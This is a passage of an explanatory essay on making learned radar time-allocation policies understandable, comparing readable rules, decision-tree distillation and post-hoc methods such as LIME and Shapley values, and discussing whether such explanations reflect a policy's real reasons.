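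A rule's next decision is easier to predict than its behavior over a hundred cycles. Suppose two similar targets received dwell times of 1.5 and 0.75 seconds, and that error is inversely proportional to dwell time, as the variance of a single measurement is in Lu and colleagues' radar. The second target's error is then twice the first's, so the rule gives them 0.75 and 1.5 seconds in the next cycle and keeps swapping the two times indefinitely. A real tracking filter combines many measurements and would probably damp this swing. Still, a designer could read the rule several times without noticing the problem, so readable policies need closed-loop tests too.

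### Turning a trained network into a tree

A readable policy can also come from a network. Distillation means training a simpler model to imitate a complex one, and the simpler model is often a decision tree, a branching series of comparisons such as "is Target 2's error above 300?" that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. For a radar it would work like this:

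1. Engineers train a network in the usual way and keep its estimates of future reward.
2. They run the network in the simulator and record the states it meets and its choice in each.
3. They give each state a weight, equal to the reward the network expects from its own choice minus the reward it expects from the worst choice.
4. They draw examples from the record, favouring states with high weights, and fit a tree to them.
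5. They let the tree run the simulated radar, record what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches, and add these examples to the record.
6. They repeat the weighting, fitting and running many times and keep the tree that performs best.

The tree can make only a limited number of comparisons, and the weights concentrate them on decisions where a mistake would lose the most reward. If the network estimates a reward of 100 for its own choice and 98 for the worst one, the weight is 2. If two aircraft are about to cross and the estimates are 100 and 40, the weight is 60, so that state is thirty times as likely to enter the training set. Running the tree itself matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, and the training set would otherwise have no examples of them.

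VIPER needs a fixed list of actions, but dwell times vary continuously. Rounding them to the nearest value on a list would probably do little harm. In 2026 Lu and colleagues also trained a version that chose each target's dwell time from a fixed list, and its overall score was within about 3 per cent of the continuous version's in all four test cases. One tree for all five targets would be unwieldy, since ten possible dwell times per target make 100,000 combinations. Engineers could instead fit one tree per target, perhaps using *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several policies that act together.

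Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, they tried to prove that their tree would never miss the ball. They instead found a case in which it did, and fixed the fault by making the paddle slightly longer. They could not attempt the proof for the real game because they had no equations for how it moves. A radar team would have equations for its simulator but only approximate ones for enemy aircraft.

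### What readability costs in performance

Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper has the most direct evidence for radar. It compares the learned policy with an equal split of tracking time, a split proportional to distance, and an optimisation method that minimises the stated tracking errors in each cycle. The scores combine tracking error with a penalty for undetected targets, and those closer to zero are better.

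| Test case | Learned policy | Equal split | Split by distance | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priorities | −19,000 | −24,200 | −19,400 | −18,200 |
| Higher priority near the radar or an asset | −35,400 | −41,000 | −39,000 | −35,900 |
| Manoeuvring target | −8,140 | −13,700 | −7,960 | −6,720 |
| Regions of interference | −51,100 | −55,700 | −55,900 | −50,500 |

The optimisation method beat the learned policy in three of four cases and lost by about 1 per cent in the other. Lu and colleagues object that the method takes 5.4 milliseconds per decision, against 1.9 for the network, and needs full knowledge of the environment's parameters. The extra time hardly matters here, since 5.4 milliseconds is about 0.2 per cent of a 2.5-second cycle. The need for full knowledge is a more serious problem, because the amount of noise in a radar's measurements may be unknown in combat.

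The distance rule performed within about 2 per cent of the learned policy in one case and slightly better in another. It did 9 or 10 per cent worse in the two cases that involved priorities and interference, but in those cases it also lacked information that the network had. The network's inputs included each target's tracking error multiplied by its priority, while the rule used only distance. A rule that shared time in proportion to the same weighted errors would have been just as readable and a much fairer test.

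The learned policy's clearest advantage was that it found new targets sooner than the three methods with a fixed search share. But the slowest of those three took nearly twice as long as the fastest, although all reserved the same share. Much of that difference is probably due to chance, because a run of 10,000 cycles would bring only about three new targets. A readable rule could also vary the search time, by giving each track just enough time to reach a set accuracy and leaving the rest for search. If a target at 5 km needs 0.1 seconds, one at 8 km needs about 0.66, and search gets the remaining 1.74 seconds. Such a rule would give distant targets more time and search more when tracking is easy, the two main patterns that Lu and colleagues observed in their network. Their comparison did not include such a rule.

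An earlier test, by Lu and colleagues in 2025, was weaker still. It compared their policy only with baselines that gave tracking various fixed shares of the radar's time and split each share equally among the targets. By their own equations, the radar must look at a target at 15 km for 625 times as long as one at 3 km to get the same accuracy, so a competent engineer would not divide the time equally between them.

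Durst and Brüggenwirth compared their network with a much stronger baseline, Q-RAM, on 20 to 150 targets. The network achieved 97 to 99 per cent of Q-RAM's value, so the readable method gave slightly better allocations in that test. The network was faster, and its speed advantage grows with the number of settings, which can reach millions in real systems. They knew of no working radar that used Q-RAM, and thought it was too slow. They also proposed a compromise in which the network only suggests the next setting for each task, while an ordinary program compares the stated values and resource requirements and allocates the resources.

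Lu and colleagues provide a less direct comparison. They fitted a linear formula to their network's behaviour in each cycle and used the formulas to run the radar. The formulas scored 44,900 on average, against 43,900 for the network (higher is better). A linear formula was therefore good enough in any one situation. But each formula contains 85 numbers and applies for only one cycle, so a crew could never learn the policy, and the radar would still need the network to produce the next formula.

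Published results for distilled trees come from other fields and depend heavily on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that trees with at most 31 decision points approached the network's performance on two weeks of unseen data. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares trees with networks on seven standard test problems. In balancing a pole on a cart, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. In one version of a lunar landing task, the tree did better, scoring 233 to the network's 149. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the tree's score of 5,023 was 44 per cent below the network's 8,898.

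HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and six continuous outputs, which makes it the closest of the seven tasks to the radar in size. Distillation could therefore reduce the radar's performance too, although dividing time among five targets may well be easier than running, which requires fast coordination between joints.

Rudin suggests two ways for governments to act on such comparisons. They could forbid unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well or, less strictly, make suppliers report how well readable methods do on the same task. A defence ministry could adopt the reporting rule by writing it into a contract, and the rule fits the British requirement to record why a team chose AI over existing technology for its riskier components. The ministry would have to specify the readable methods, because otherwise a supplier could satisfy the clause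 by reporting how well an equal split does.

### Trees that are too large to read

Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, but VIPER's trees had up to 1,000 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the comparisons behind a tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 decision points per agent when the longest path had 15 comparisons, and about 4,200 when it had 20.

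The tree's size matters less to an investigator than to a crew. An investigator who wants to know why Target 3 got a long look can follow the comparisons that produced the dwell time, of which there are at most 20. A crew that wants to anticipate the radar would have to learn the whole tree, though a summary of the upper branches can help. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a tree with 100 endpoints whose dominant behaviour consists of a few checks on how a substation is connected, leading to two switching actions. The tree chose the same action as the neural network it was distilled from in only 78.3 per cent of test states. This need not matter if the tree replaces the network and performs well, but as a description of a network still in use, the tree would be wrong about one time in five.

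Some of a tree's size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not give the best performance for their size. Better inputs can also shrink a tree. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many comparisons to express "Target 1's error is larger than Target 2's". If engineers supply the ratio of the two errors as an input, one comparison is enough. The invented rule for three targets takes one line as a formula but would need a large tree. A formula, like the one Hou and colleagues found for transmitter power, may therefore suit a radar better.

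### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

A rule is only as understandable as the quantities in it. Bastani and colleagues' Pong decision tree received the positions of the ball and paddles rather than the pixels on the screen. Many later systems that play video games use a neural network to find such positions, so a person can read the rule but not how its inputs were produced. A radar could have the same weakness. The rule "look twice as long at missiles" is clear, but if a network decides what counts as a missile, people may still not know why the radar looked longer at a particular object.

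The five-target radar avoids most of this problem because its positions and tracking errors come from an extended Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with measurements, whose equations engineers can check. But the tracking error is still an estimate. In the published equations, it depends on the noise and manoeuvring assumptions built into the filter, and it does not rise just because a measurement falls far from the prediction. If an aircraft turns harder than those assumptions allow for, the estimated error can stay small while the true error grows, and a rule based on that estimate will give the aircraft too little radar time. The crew would need to know about this limitation as well as the rule.

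### An enemy who knows the rule

If a crew can foresee what a rule will decide, an enemy may too. Rudin answers a civilian version of this objection by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed. When a credit score is well designed, for instance, people who try to raise their scores become more creditworthy. This argument does not apply well to war, because an enemy who makes a decoy harder to track does not help the defender.

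Suppose Target 1 is a decoy that uses jamming to raise its tracking error from 4 to 16. Under the invented rule, it then gets 1.8 of the 2.25 seconds, which leaves the two real aircraft 0.225 seconds each. An engineer can find this weakness by reading the formula and can limit any target to half the tracking time. The real aircraft then get 0.5625 seconds each, as before. The engineer could also vary the dwell times slightly at random so that an enemy could not predict any one look exactly.

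Using an unreadable network would not keep the pattern secret. Lu and colleagues' policy also gives more time to targets in interference, and they discovered this by watching the simulation. Combat aircraft carry receivers that detect radar beams, so an enemy could learn the pattern by measuring how long each look lasts. An enemy who captured the equipment could run the network as often as needed to find it. The defender can classify a readable rule, like a network's parameters, and its own engineers would at least have a chance to read the rule and find the weakness first.

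## The case for explaining a learned radar policy after the fact

Engineers can also look for weaknesses in a network without replacing it. People who favour post-hoc explanation would keep whichever policy performs best and add a separate program that reports which inputs drove each decision. Their case is strongest where readable policies perform much worse, as the distilled tree did on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. It is weaker for the five-target radar, where simple rules came close to the network. But post-hoc methods are also convenient. They work on an existing network, and many of them only need to feed it inputs and collect its outputs. A defence ministry could use the same method on networks from several suppliers without knowing their internal design.

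Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, and argued that a model can score well on tests for bad reasons. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A radar network could learn a similar accidental correlation if, for example, the hardest targets in its training scenarios usually came from the north.

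### How LIME explains one allocation

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one decision by fitting a surrogate model, in this case a simple linear formula, to the network's behaviour in similar situations. Lu and colleagues applied it to their radar in June 2025. The earlier example, in which the radar looked longer at Target 3 than at Target 2, came from time slot 4,000 of a test run. Ordinary LIME would explain that allocation as follows:

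1. Record the state. With two targets, at most seven of the sixteen inputs are in use: four coordinates, two tracking costs and the penalty weight.
2. Make 10,000 altered copies of the state by adding a random amount to each input in use. The typical size of the change depends on how much that input varied while the trained policy was running the radar.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its dwell times.
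4. Give each copy a weight that falls as its distance from the real state grows.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded dwell times, so that errors on copies with high weights count most.
6. Read the formula's coefficients as the importance of each input.

Steps 4 and 5 use these equations:

wₖ = √exp(−Dₖ² / a²)

total error = Σ wₖ ‖π(sₖ) − (W·sₖ + b)‖² + c‖W‖²

Here sₖ is an altered copy, Dₖ is its distance from the real state, and a sets how quickly the weight wₖ falls. The network's dwell times for that copy are π(sₖ), and the formula's are W·sₖ + b. The program finds the coefficients W and constants b that minimize the total error. The last term, with c set at 0.001, discourages very large coefficients.

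In an invented example, the part of the formula that matters for Target 3 might be:

dwell time = 0.3 + 0.0001 × (Target 3's tracking cost) − 0.00005 × (Target 2's tracking cost)

With tracking costs of 8,000 and 3,000 square metres, this gives 0.95 seconds. Raising Target 3's cost by 1,000 square metres would add 0.1 seconds, and raising Target 2's by the same amount would subtract 0.05 seconds. An engineer could then report that the radar spent a long time on Target 3 mainly because its position was uncertain.

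Coordinates are harder to interpret this way. If a target is 10 km due east, moving it 1 km further east increases its distance by 1 km, but moving it 1 km north increases its distance by only about 0.05 km. Even if the network responded only to distance, the formula would give the east–west coordinate a large coefficient and the north–south coordinate a coefficient near zero. Lu and colleagues kept the coordinates, but Ribeiro and colleagues allow an explanation to use different inputs from the model's own, so an engineer could use distance and bearing instead.

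It is also unclear how local Lu and colleagues' formulas are. They set a at 2.5 and define D as the ordinary distance between two states. But they scale the network's inputs down so far that moving a target 40 km, across the radar's whole area, gives a D of only 0.004 and a weight of 0.999999. As written, these settings give every copy almost the same weight. Programmers usually rescale inputs so that a typical variation in each one counts as 1, and Lu and colleagues may have done this without mentioning it. Even then, a copy in which all seven inputs had changed by a typical amount would have a weight of 0.57, so the formula would describe the network's behaviour over a fairly wide range of situations.

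### A second network to keep the copies plausible

Lu and colleagues found that tracking cost rises with distance in recorded states. Ordinary LIME changes each input separately, so it can pair a distance of 15 km with the tracking cost of a target at 3 km. The radar would seldom or never encounter such a state, so the network's response to it is weak evidence of how the network normally behaves.

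Their modified method, DL-LIME, preserves this relationship with a second neural network, which predicts the five tracking costs from the ten coordinates and the penalty weight. The team trained this second network on states recorded while the finished policy was running the radar. To make an altered copy, the program changes only the coordinates and the penalty weight, then fills in the costs that the second network predicts. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

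The second network has layers of 128 and 64 units and 10,117 parameters, so the explanation of one unreadable network now depends on another. Its predictions are also only as good as its training record. Suppose that record contains no interference, and an engineer wants to know why the radar spent so long on a jammed target. The target's real tracking cost is unusually high, but the second network would give most of the 10,000 copies a cost that is normal for their position, so few of them would resemble the situation the engineer asked about.

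### What Lu and colleagues measured

Lu and colleagues compared the network's dwell times with those from the fitted formula every 500 time slots, giving 100 comparisons in a run of 50,000 slots. They measured utility for the two LIME methods by letting the formulas control the radar, with a new formula in every slot.

| | Mean error | Average utility | Seconds per explanation | Share of slots with the highest utility |
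|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | – | 43,900 | – | 48.57% |
| Ordinary LIME | 2.27 | 40,100 | 0.42 | 11.20% |
| DL-LIME | 1.95 | 44,900 | 1.70 | 40.23% |

Lu and colleagues charted how much each input mattered to the network's choice of dwell times in two time slots. In slot 4,000, the most important input for Target 2's dwell time was Target 2's own tracking cost, and the same was true of Target 3. The other targets' costs also mattered considerably, so Lu and colleagues concluded that the network weighs the targets against each other. They also charted three dwell times in slot 7,000 and described the pattern as consistent across the charts.

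This is a sensible account of the decision in slot 4,000, since Target 3 was farther away and therefore harder to track. But an engineer might have guessed it from the reward, which falls as tracking costs rise. An unexpected result, such as a large coefficient for bearing, would have been more informative. Lu and colleagues do not discuss how much the penalty weight mattered, although its influence would probably surprise a crew. Their utility test required 50,000 fitted formulas, so they could have counted how often each input ranked first. The five charts they present cover only two moments, which is too few to show how general the pattern is.

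Lu and colleagues found the network's two main patterns, longer looks at distant targets and more search when tracking is easy, by plotting dwell times beside the targets' distances, not by using LIME. A crew could learn the patterns from the same plot.

### How well the formulas matched the network

The mean error should measure how far the formula's dwell times were from the network's, but the paper does not give its unit. If the unit is seconds, an error of 1.95 is 78 per cent of the longest dwell time the network can choose, which would make the explanation useless.

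The average error of 1.95 is probably not in seconds, however. The paper's equation averages over the five targets. If both allocations fit within the 2.5-second cycle, they differ most when the network gives all the time to one target and the formula gives it all to another. The differences then add up to 5 seconds, or 1 second per target. An average of 1.95 seconds would need a total difference of 9.75 seconds, which is possible only if at least one allocation greatly overruns the cycle. Formulas that inaccurate could hardly have run the radar as well as they did, and Lu and colleagues' plots show the two sets of dwell times following each other closely. If the figure is a percentage of the cycle, the error is about 0.05 seconds, which would be very good.

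DL-LIME's error was 14 per cent lower than the other method's, whatever unit is used. Whether either error is small enough remains unknown. It would help to have the error in seconds for tracked targets only, and the error from predicting each target's average dwell time. For the question about Targets 2 and 3, an engineer would also want to know how often the formula and the network disagreed about which target got more time.

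Utility cannot fill this gap, because a surrogate can score higher than the policy it is meant to explain and still misdescribe it. Lu and colleagues use utility as a second test of how well the formulas capture the network's behaviour, but a perfect copy would score exactly what the network scored. DL-LIME scored about 2 per cent more, so its formulas must have allocated time differently. Fitting a formula to thousands of states may have smoothed out some of the network's poorer choices, or the difference could be chance, because the run brings so few new targets.

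As a remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest calculating how well the formula fits the network's outputs and showing the result with the explanation. This needs no new experiment, because the program already has the output for all 10,000 copies. The researchers warn that if a model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that describes it well. A radar could show a reason only when the fit was good, and otherwise show the dwell times alone.

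### Computing time

A DL-LIME explanation takes 1.70 seconds, four times as long as an ordinary LIME explanation. That is 68 per cent of a cycle, so in the published test an explanation would be ready just before the next allocation. Lu and colleagues reported in 2026 that a similar network took 1.9 milliseconds to make a single decision. The explanation takes nearly 900 times as long, though the hardware may have differed. Using fewer copies speeds up the calculation but increases the error.

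This delay hardly matters to engineers. If the radar logs its inputs, they can generate the explanations after the mission, when one computer could explain an hour's 1,440 allocations in about 41 minutes. A live display is more demanding, especially with more targets. A radar of the same design that tracked 100 targets would have 301 inputs and 100 dwell times to explain, and nobody has published timings for that.

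No operators took part in the June 2025 study, so it does not show whether a crew would understand a chart of coefficients or whether an engineer could use one to find a fault.

### Other ways to explain a policy

LIME's coefficients describe how the dwell time would change if an input changed, while Shapley values divide the difference between this decision and an average one among the inputs. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. In an invented example with two inputs, the network gives Target 3 an average of 0.5 seconds. The average is 1.1 seconds among states with Target 3's current tracking cost and 0.4 seconds among states with Target 2's current cost. With both costs at their current values, the network gives Target 3 0.9 seconds.

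Learning Target 3's cost before Target 2's raises the expected dwell time by 0.6 seconds, from 0.5 to 1.1. Learning it after Target 2's raises the expected dwell time by 0.5 seconds, from 0.4 to 0.9. The Shapley value of Target 3's cost is the average of these two increases, 0.55 seconds. The same calculation gives −0.15 seconds for Target 2's cost. The two values add up to 0.4 seconds, exactly the difference between the dwell time in this decision and the average dwell time. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to this difference.

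Shapley values take a lot of computing, which is why Lu and colleagues preferred LIME. An exact calculation for sixteen inputs needs an average for each of 65,536 combinations of known and unknown inputs. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one model to estimate those averages and another to predict the Shapley values directly, so that each explanation takes a single pass through a network. They could calculate the exact values for a code-breaking game with eight inputs and 53 states, and the average squared error there fell below 0.01. Training also worked for a version with 36 inputs, but they could not check those explanations because the exact calculation was too large.

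Beechey and Şimşek tested only policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. They expect the method to extend to continuous actions such as dwell times, but consider continuous inputs such as coordinates a harder problem. They found that explanations can go out of date when the policy changes. The error in the explanations rose sharply as the game-playing policy improved, unless the explaining model received at least ten updates for each update to the policy. A radar team that retrained its scheduler would therefore have to retrain the explaining model and test it again. *ReShap* (2026) addresses policies with many inputs and several simultaneous actions, which would include a radar policy that sets many dwell times at once.

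Shapley values can also describe a pattern over several minutes. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually calculate them for every state in one or more runs and then examine them together. A two-minute shortage of search time would require combining 48 explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates what a policy does from the results it gets and from predictions of those results. For instance, a target's bearing might strongly affect its dwell time without affecting the radar's performance.

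Reward decomposition explains a choice by the rewards expected from it. The radar's reward combines tracking, search and a penalty, but its critic network estimates only their total. Separate estimates might show that a longer look at Target 3 should gain 700 points in tracking and lose 300 in search. A commander could understand that and disagree with it, which is hard to do with a list of coefficients. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, instead break the expected results down by time and compare the action taken with alternatives. This could reveal that a long look helps now but, half a minute later, delays the discovery of new aircraft.

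Counterfactuals describe how things could have gone differently. Some change the state until the policy acts differently, as in the earlier example of raising Target 2's tracking cost until the target got the longer look. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to learned policies only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Counterfactuals that change the actions instead have been tried in somewhat less simple settings. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have earned a higher reward. In one simulated hour of insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, slightly different doses raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

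After a late detection, an investigator could similarly ask what small change in the dwell times would have found the aircraft sooner. The answer would show that the radar had a better option, but not why the network didn't take it.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches for a policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. Like the radar, the policy sets continuous quantities and has competing goals. A language model interprets a question in ordinary words and chooses a tool to answer it, which may be a Shapley-type calculation, a breakdown of the reward or a counterfactual. It chose the right tool 96.7 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure whether the explanations were true.

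Users can also ask what would have happened under a different rule, such as switching a pump fully on or off. The language model writes that rule as a program, and a simulator runs it alongside the learned policy. For a radar, an engineer could replay ten minutes under a rule that divides the radar's time according to distance, and see which aircraft the radar would have found sooner. This is a fairly direct test of whether the network is worth having, though the result depends on the simulator.

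### Heatmaps for military image sensors

Military researchers have more experience explaining networks that recognise objects in images. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes how a heatmap, like those in Rudin's husky example, might help an officer in a submarine. The classifier assigns 28 per cent confidence to a vessel seen through the periscope being a training ship, a mainly civilian type, and 20 per cent to it being a patrol boat. The heatmap shows that something at the bow raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, identifies the vessel as a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

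The classifier and heatmaps were real, but the officer was fictional and the image was chosen to suit the story. The officer learned of the uncertainty from the confidence scores and identified the harpoon by eye, so the heatmap only showed where to zoom. This helped because people can recognise a harpoon. An operator cannot look at a tracking cost in the same way and see whether the network was right to respond to it.

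Heatmaps have a better record of helping engineers find faults. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as the radar moves. For over 25 years, researchers have tested recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of such pictures showing ten military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a study by Heiligers and Huizing of a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate. Heatmaps showed that for six of the ten vehicles, the network relied on the clutter around them. The test score did not reveal this because the training and test pictures had similar backgrounds.

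Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this reliance with Shapley values in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They divided each picture into vehicle, shadow and clutter, which leaves only eight combinations to try. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution. Anyone who chose the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

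Shaya tested the background more directly by blanking out the vehicles. A modern network trained on what remained named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, though not that a network trained on whole pictures uses it. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent with whole pictures and 30.8 per cent with the vehicle alone, so the background reduced accuracy in that test. Heatmaps can alert engineers to such a fault, but measuring its effect on accuracy required a test with altered pictures.

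Engineers could check the scheduler in a similar way. If LIME gave a target's bearing a large coefficient, they could rotate every target around the radar by the same angle and see whether the dwell times changed. The simulated radar covers all directions equally, so the dwell times should stay the same.

Engineers can also misread a heatmap by assuming they know what it should show. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six heatmap methods on radar images. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background, which the paper treats as a weakness probably caused by how such radars form images. It favors methods that pick out the target clearly. But Heiligers and Huizing also used Grad-CAM, and they took the highlighted background as evidence about the network. If a network does rely on the background, a heatmap that neatly outlines the vehicle is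 misleading.

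## Whether after-the-fact explanations give the policy's real reasons

A formula can predict a network's decisions correctly and still be wrong about what caused them. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate model's outputs match those of the policy it explains. Faithfulness is whether the factors named in an explanation are the ones that determine the policy's output. Some researchers use the terms interchangeably, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), but the difference matters for a radar. Lu and colleagues measured fidelity when they compared their formulas' dwell times with the network's, but an operator who drops a target because an alert gives the target's rising uncertainty as the cause is relying on faithfulness.

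Critics and defenders of post-hoc explanation disagree most directly about whether it gives the policy's real reasons. Rudin objected that a separate explanation must differ from the network for some inputs. Correlated inputs cause a worse problem, because an explanation can then match the network's decisions in every state the radar meets and still give the wrong reason for them.

### A perfect fit that names the wrong input

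Suppose a radar policy sets each dwell time from distance alone. The dwell time in seconds equals d, the target's distance in tens of kilometres, so a target at 10 km gets one second. The policy also receives the target's tracking cost, c, but never uses it. In every state the radar encounters, c happens to equal 2d.

An engineer who doesn't know the rule fits a linear surrogate:

dwell time = a × d + b × c

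Because c is always 2d, the right-hand side equals (a + 2b) × d, and the fit is perfect whenever a + 2b = 1. The true rule satisfies this, but so do infinitely many others. They all fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on the small penalty on large coefficients that Lu and colleagues, among others, include in the fit. That penalty favours the smallest a² + b².

| Surrogate | a | b | a + 2b | a² + b² |
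|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, distance only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The one the penalty selects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The resulting explanation gives the unused input twice the coefficient of the input that matters. For a target at 10 km, it attributes 0.8 of the one second to the tracking cost. Rescaling the inputs to vary equally would help a little, but the penalty would then split the attribution evenly, so half would still go to an input the policy ignores.

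The mistake matters when cost stops tracking distance. Suppose jamming raises the cost of the target at 10 km from 2 to 5 without the target moving. The surrogate predicts a dwell time of 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 seconds, but the policy still gives one second. A different policy, which sets the dwell time to half the cost, would give 2.5 seconds. The two policies behaved identically before the jamming, so the engineer would have obtained the same explanation for both. An enemy could use jamming to make the second radar spend more time on a target, but not the first, and the engineer can't tell from the explanation which radar they have.

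### Realistic states and impossible ones

The ambiguity comes from the altered copies to which the engineer fits the surrogate. If the program changes the distance and then fills in the matching cost, every copy satisfies c = 2d and all the surrogates fit. If it changes the two inputs independently, only the true rule fits every copy. For example, when a copy combines a distance of 1 with a cost of 3, the policy still gives one second, but the surrogate with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 predicts 1.4.

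The drawback, as with ordinary LIME, is that some copies are states the radar never encounters. These copies do no harm when the policy is a one-line formula, but a neural network may respond arbitrarily to states outside its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example with two correlated inputs, in which some of the independently sampled points lie well outside the training data.

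Researchers who use Shapley values have argued for years about whether to use realistic or independent sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second input always equals the first, but the model ignores it. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Realistic sampling credits each input with 0.25, while independent sampling credits the first input with all 0.5. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent sampling.

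Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between realistic and independent sampling depends on the question. Realistic sampling gave body mass index credit for a model's predictions of death within five years, although the model did not use it. When they reset each loan applicant's highest-ranked inputs to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much further if independent sampling had produced the ranking. Realistic sampling was better at finding which of 1,000 genes affected a simulated response to a drug, where the model was only a tool for learning about biology. Independent sampling therefore suits an engineer who asks what a radar network responds to, because the engineer, like the loan applicant, needs to know about the model itself.

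### Whether tracking cost really dominates

DL-LIME uses realistic sampling, so a tracking cost never changes in the altered copies without other inputs changing too. Lu and colleagues could therefore have found that a target's own tracking cost had "dominant importance" for its dwell time even if the network relied mostly on position.

The radar differs from the invented example in that its network receives coordinates instead of distance. Tracking cost is not a linear function of coordinates, so the fit can partly separate their effects. But it may favour tracking cost for the wrong reason. Suppose the network makes the radar look longer at distant targets in every direction. A linear formula cannot express that over a wide area using east–west and north–south coordinates, but it can using tracking cost, which rises with distance in every direction. Tracking cost could then rank first only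 because it stands in for distance.

The finding may still be true. The reward falls as tracking costs rise, so training is likely to produce a network that uses those costs. Lu and colleagues' 2026 policy also gave more time to targets in interference, which raises a target's tracking cost without changing its position. But that was a different network, and if the interference stayed in the same places during training, it could have learned to respond to those locations instead of the costs.

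The missing experiment would raise one target's tracking cost, hold the other inputs fixed, and measure the change in dwell time. Ordinary LIME does vary the costs separately, but Lu and colleagues charted input importance only for DL-LIME. The finding would be more credible if ordinary LIME also ranked tracking cost first in time slot 4,000, even though varying the costs separately produces impossible states.

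### What a score can tell an engineer

Shapley values do not depend on a penalty like LIME's, but they can mislead an engineer about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every scoring method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the present output and the average one. It is linear if, for a model that just adds up separate effects of its inputs, it scores each input on its own effect alone. Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients, which add up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference state.

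Suppose a network sets Target 3's dwell time from its tracking cost alone, and gives 0.9 seconds now and 0.5 seconds on average. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference, 0.4. The score would be the same whether a slightly higher cost lengthened the dwell time, shortened it or made no difference, because the calculation doesn't use the slope at the present cost. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any reasonably flexible class of networks contains pairs with the same score and opposite behaviour near the present state. Someone who sees only the score, and has to be right about every network in the class, can do no better than guess how the network behaves there.

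That is a worst case, and training might seldom produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The theorem does not cover LIME, which sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, the kind a radar scheduler receives. In other cases LIME did no better than guessing, and users could not know in advance which result they would get.

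A test on language models gave a similar result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with what happened when researchers changed those features. The correlation was 0.256 for the size of a feature's effect and close to zero for its direction. Scores of that quality could help a radar engineer decide which inputs to examine first, but they would not show whether a higher tracking cost lengthens or shortens a look.

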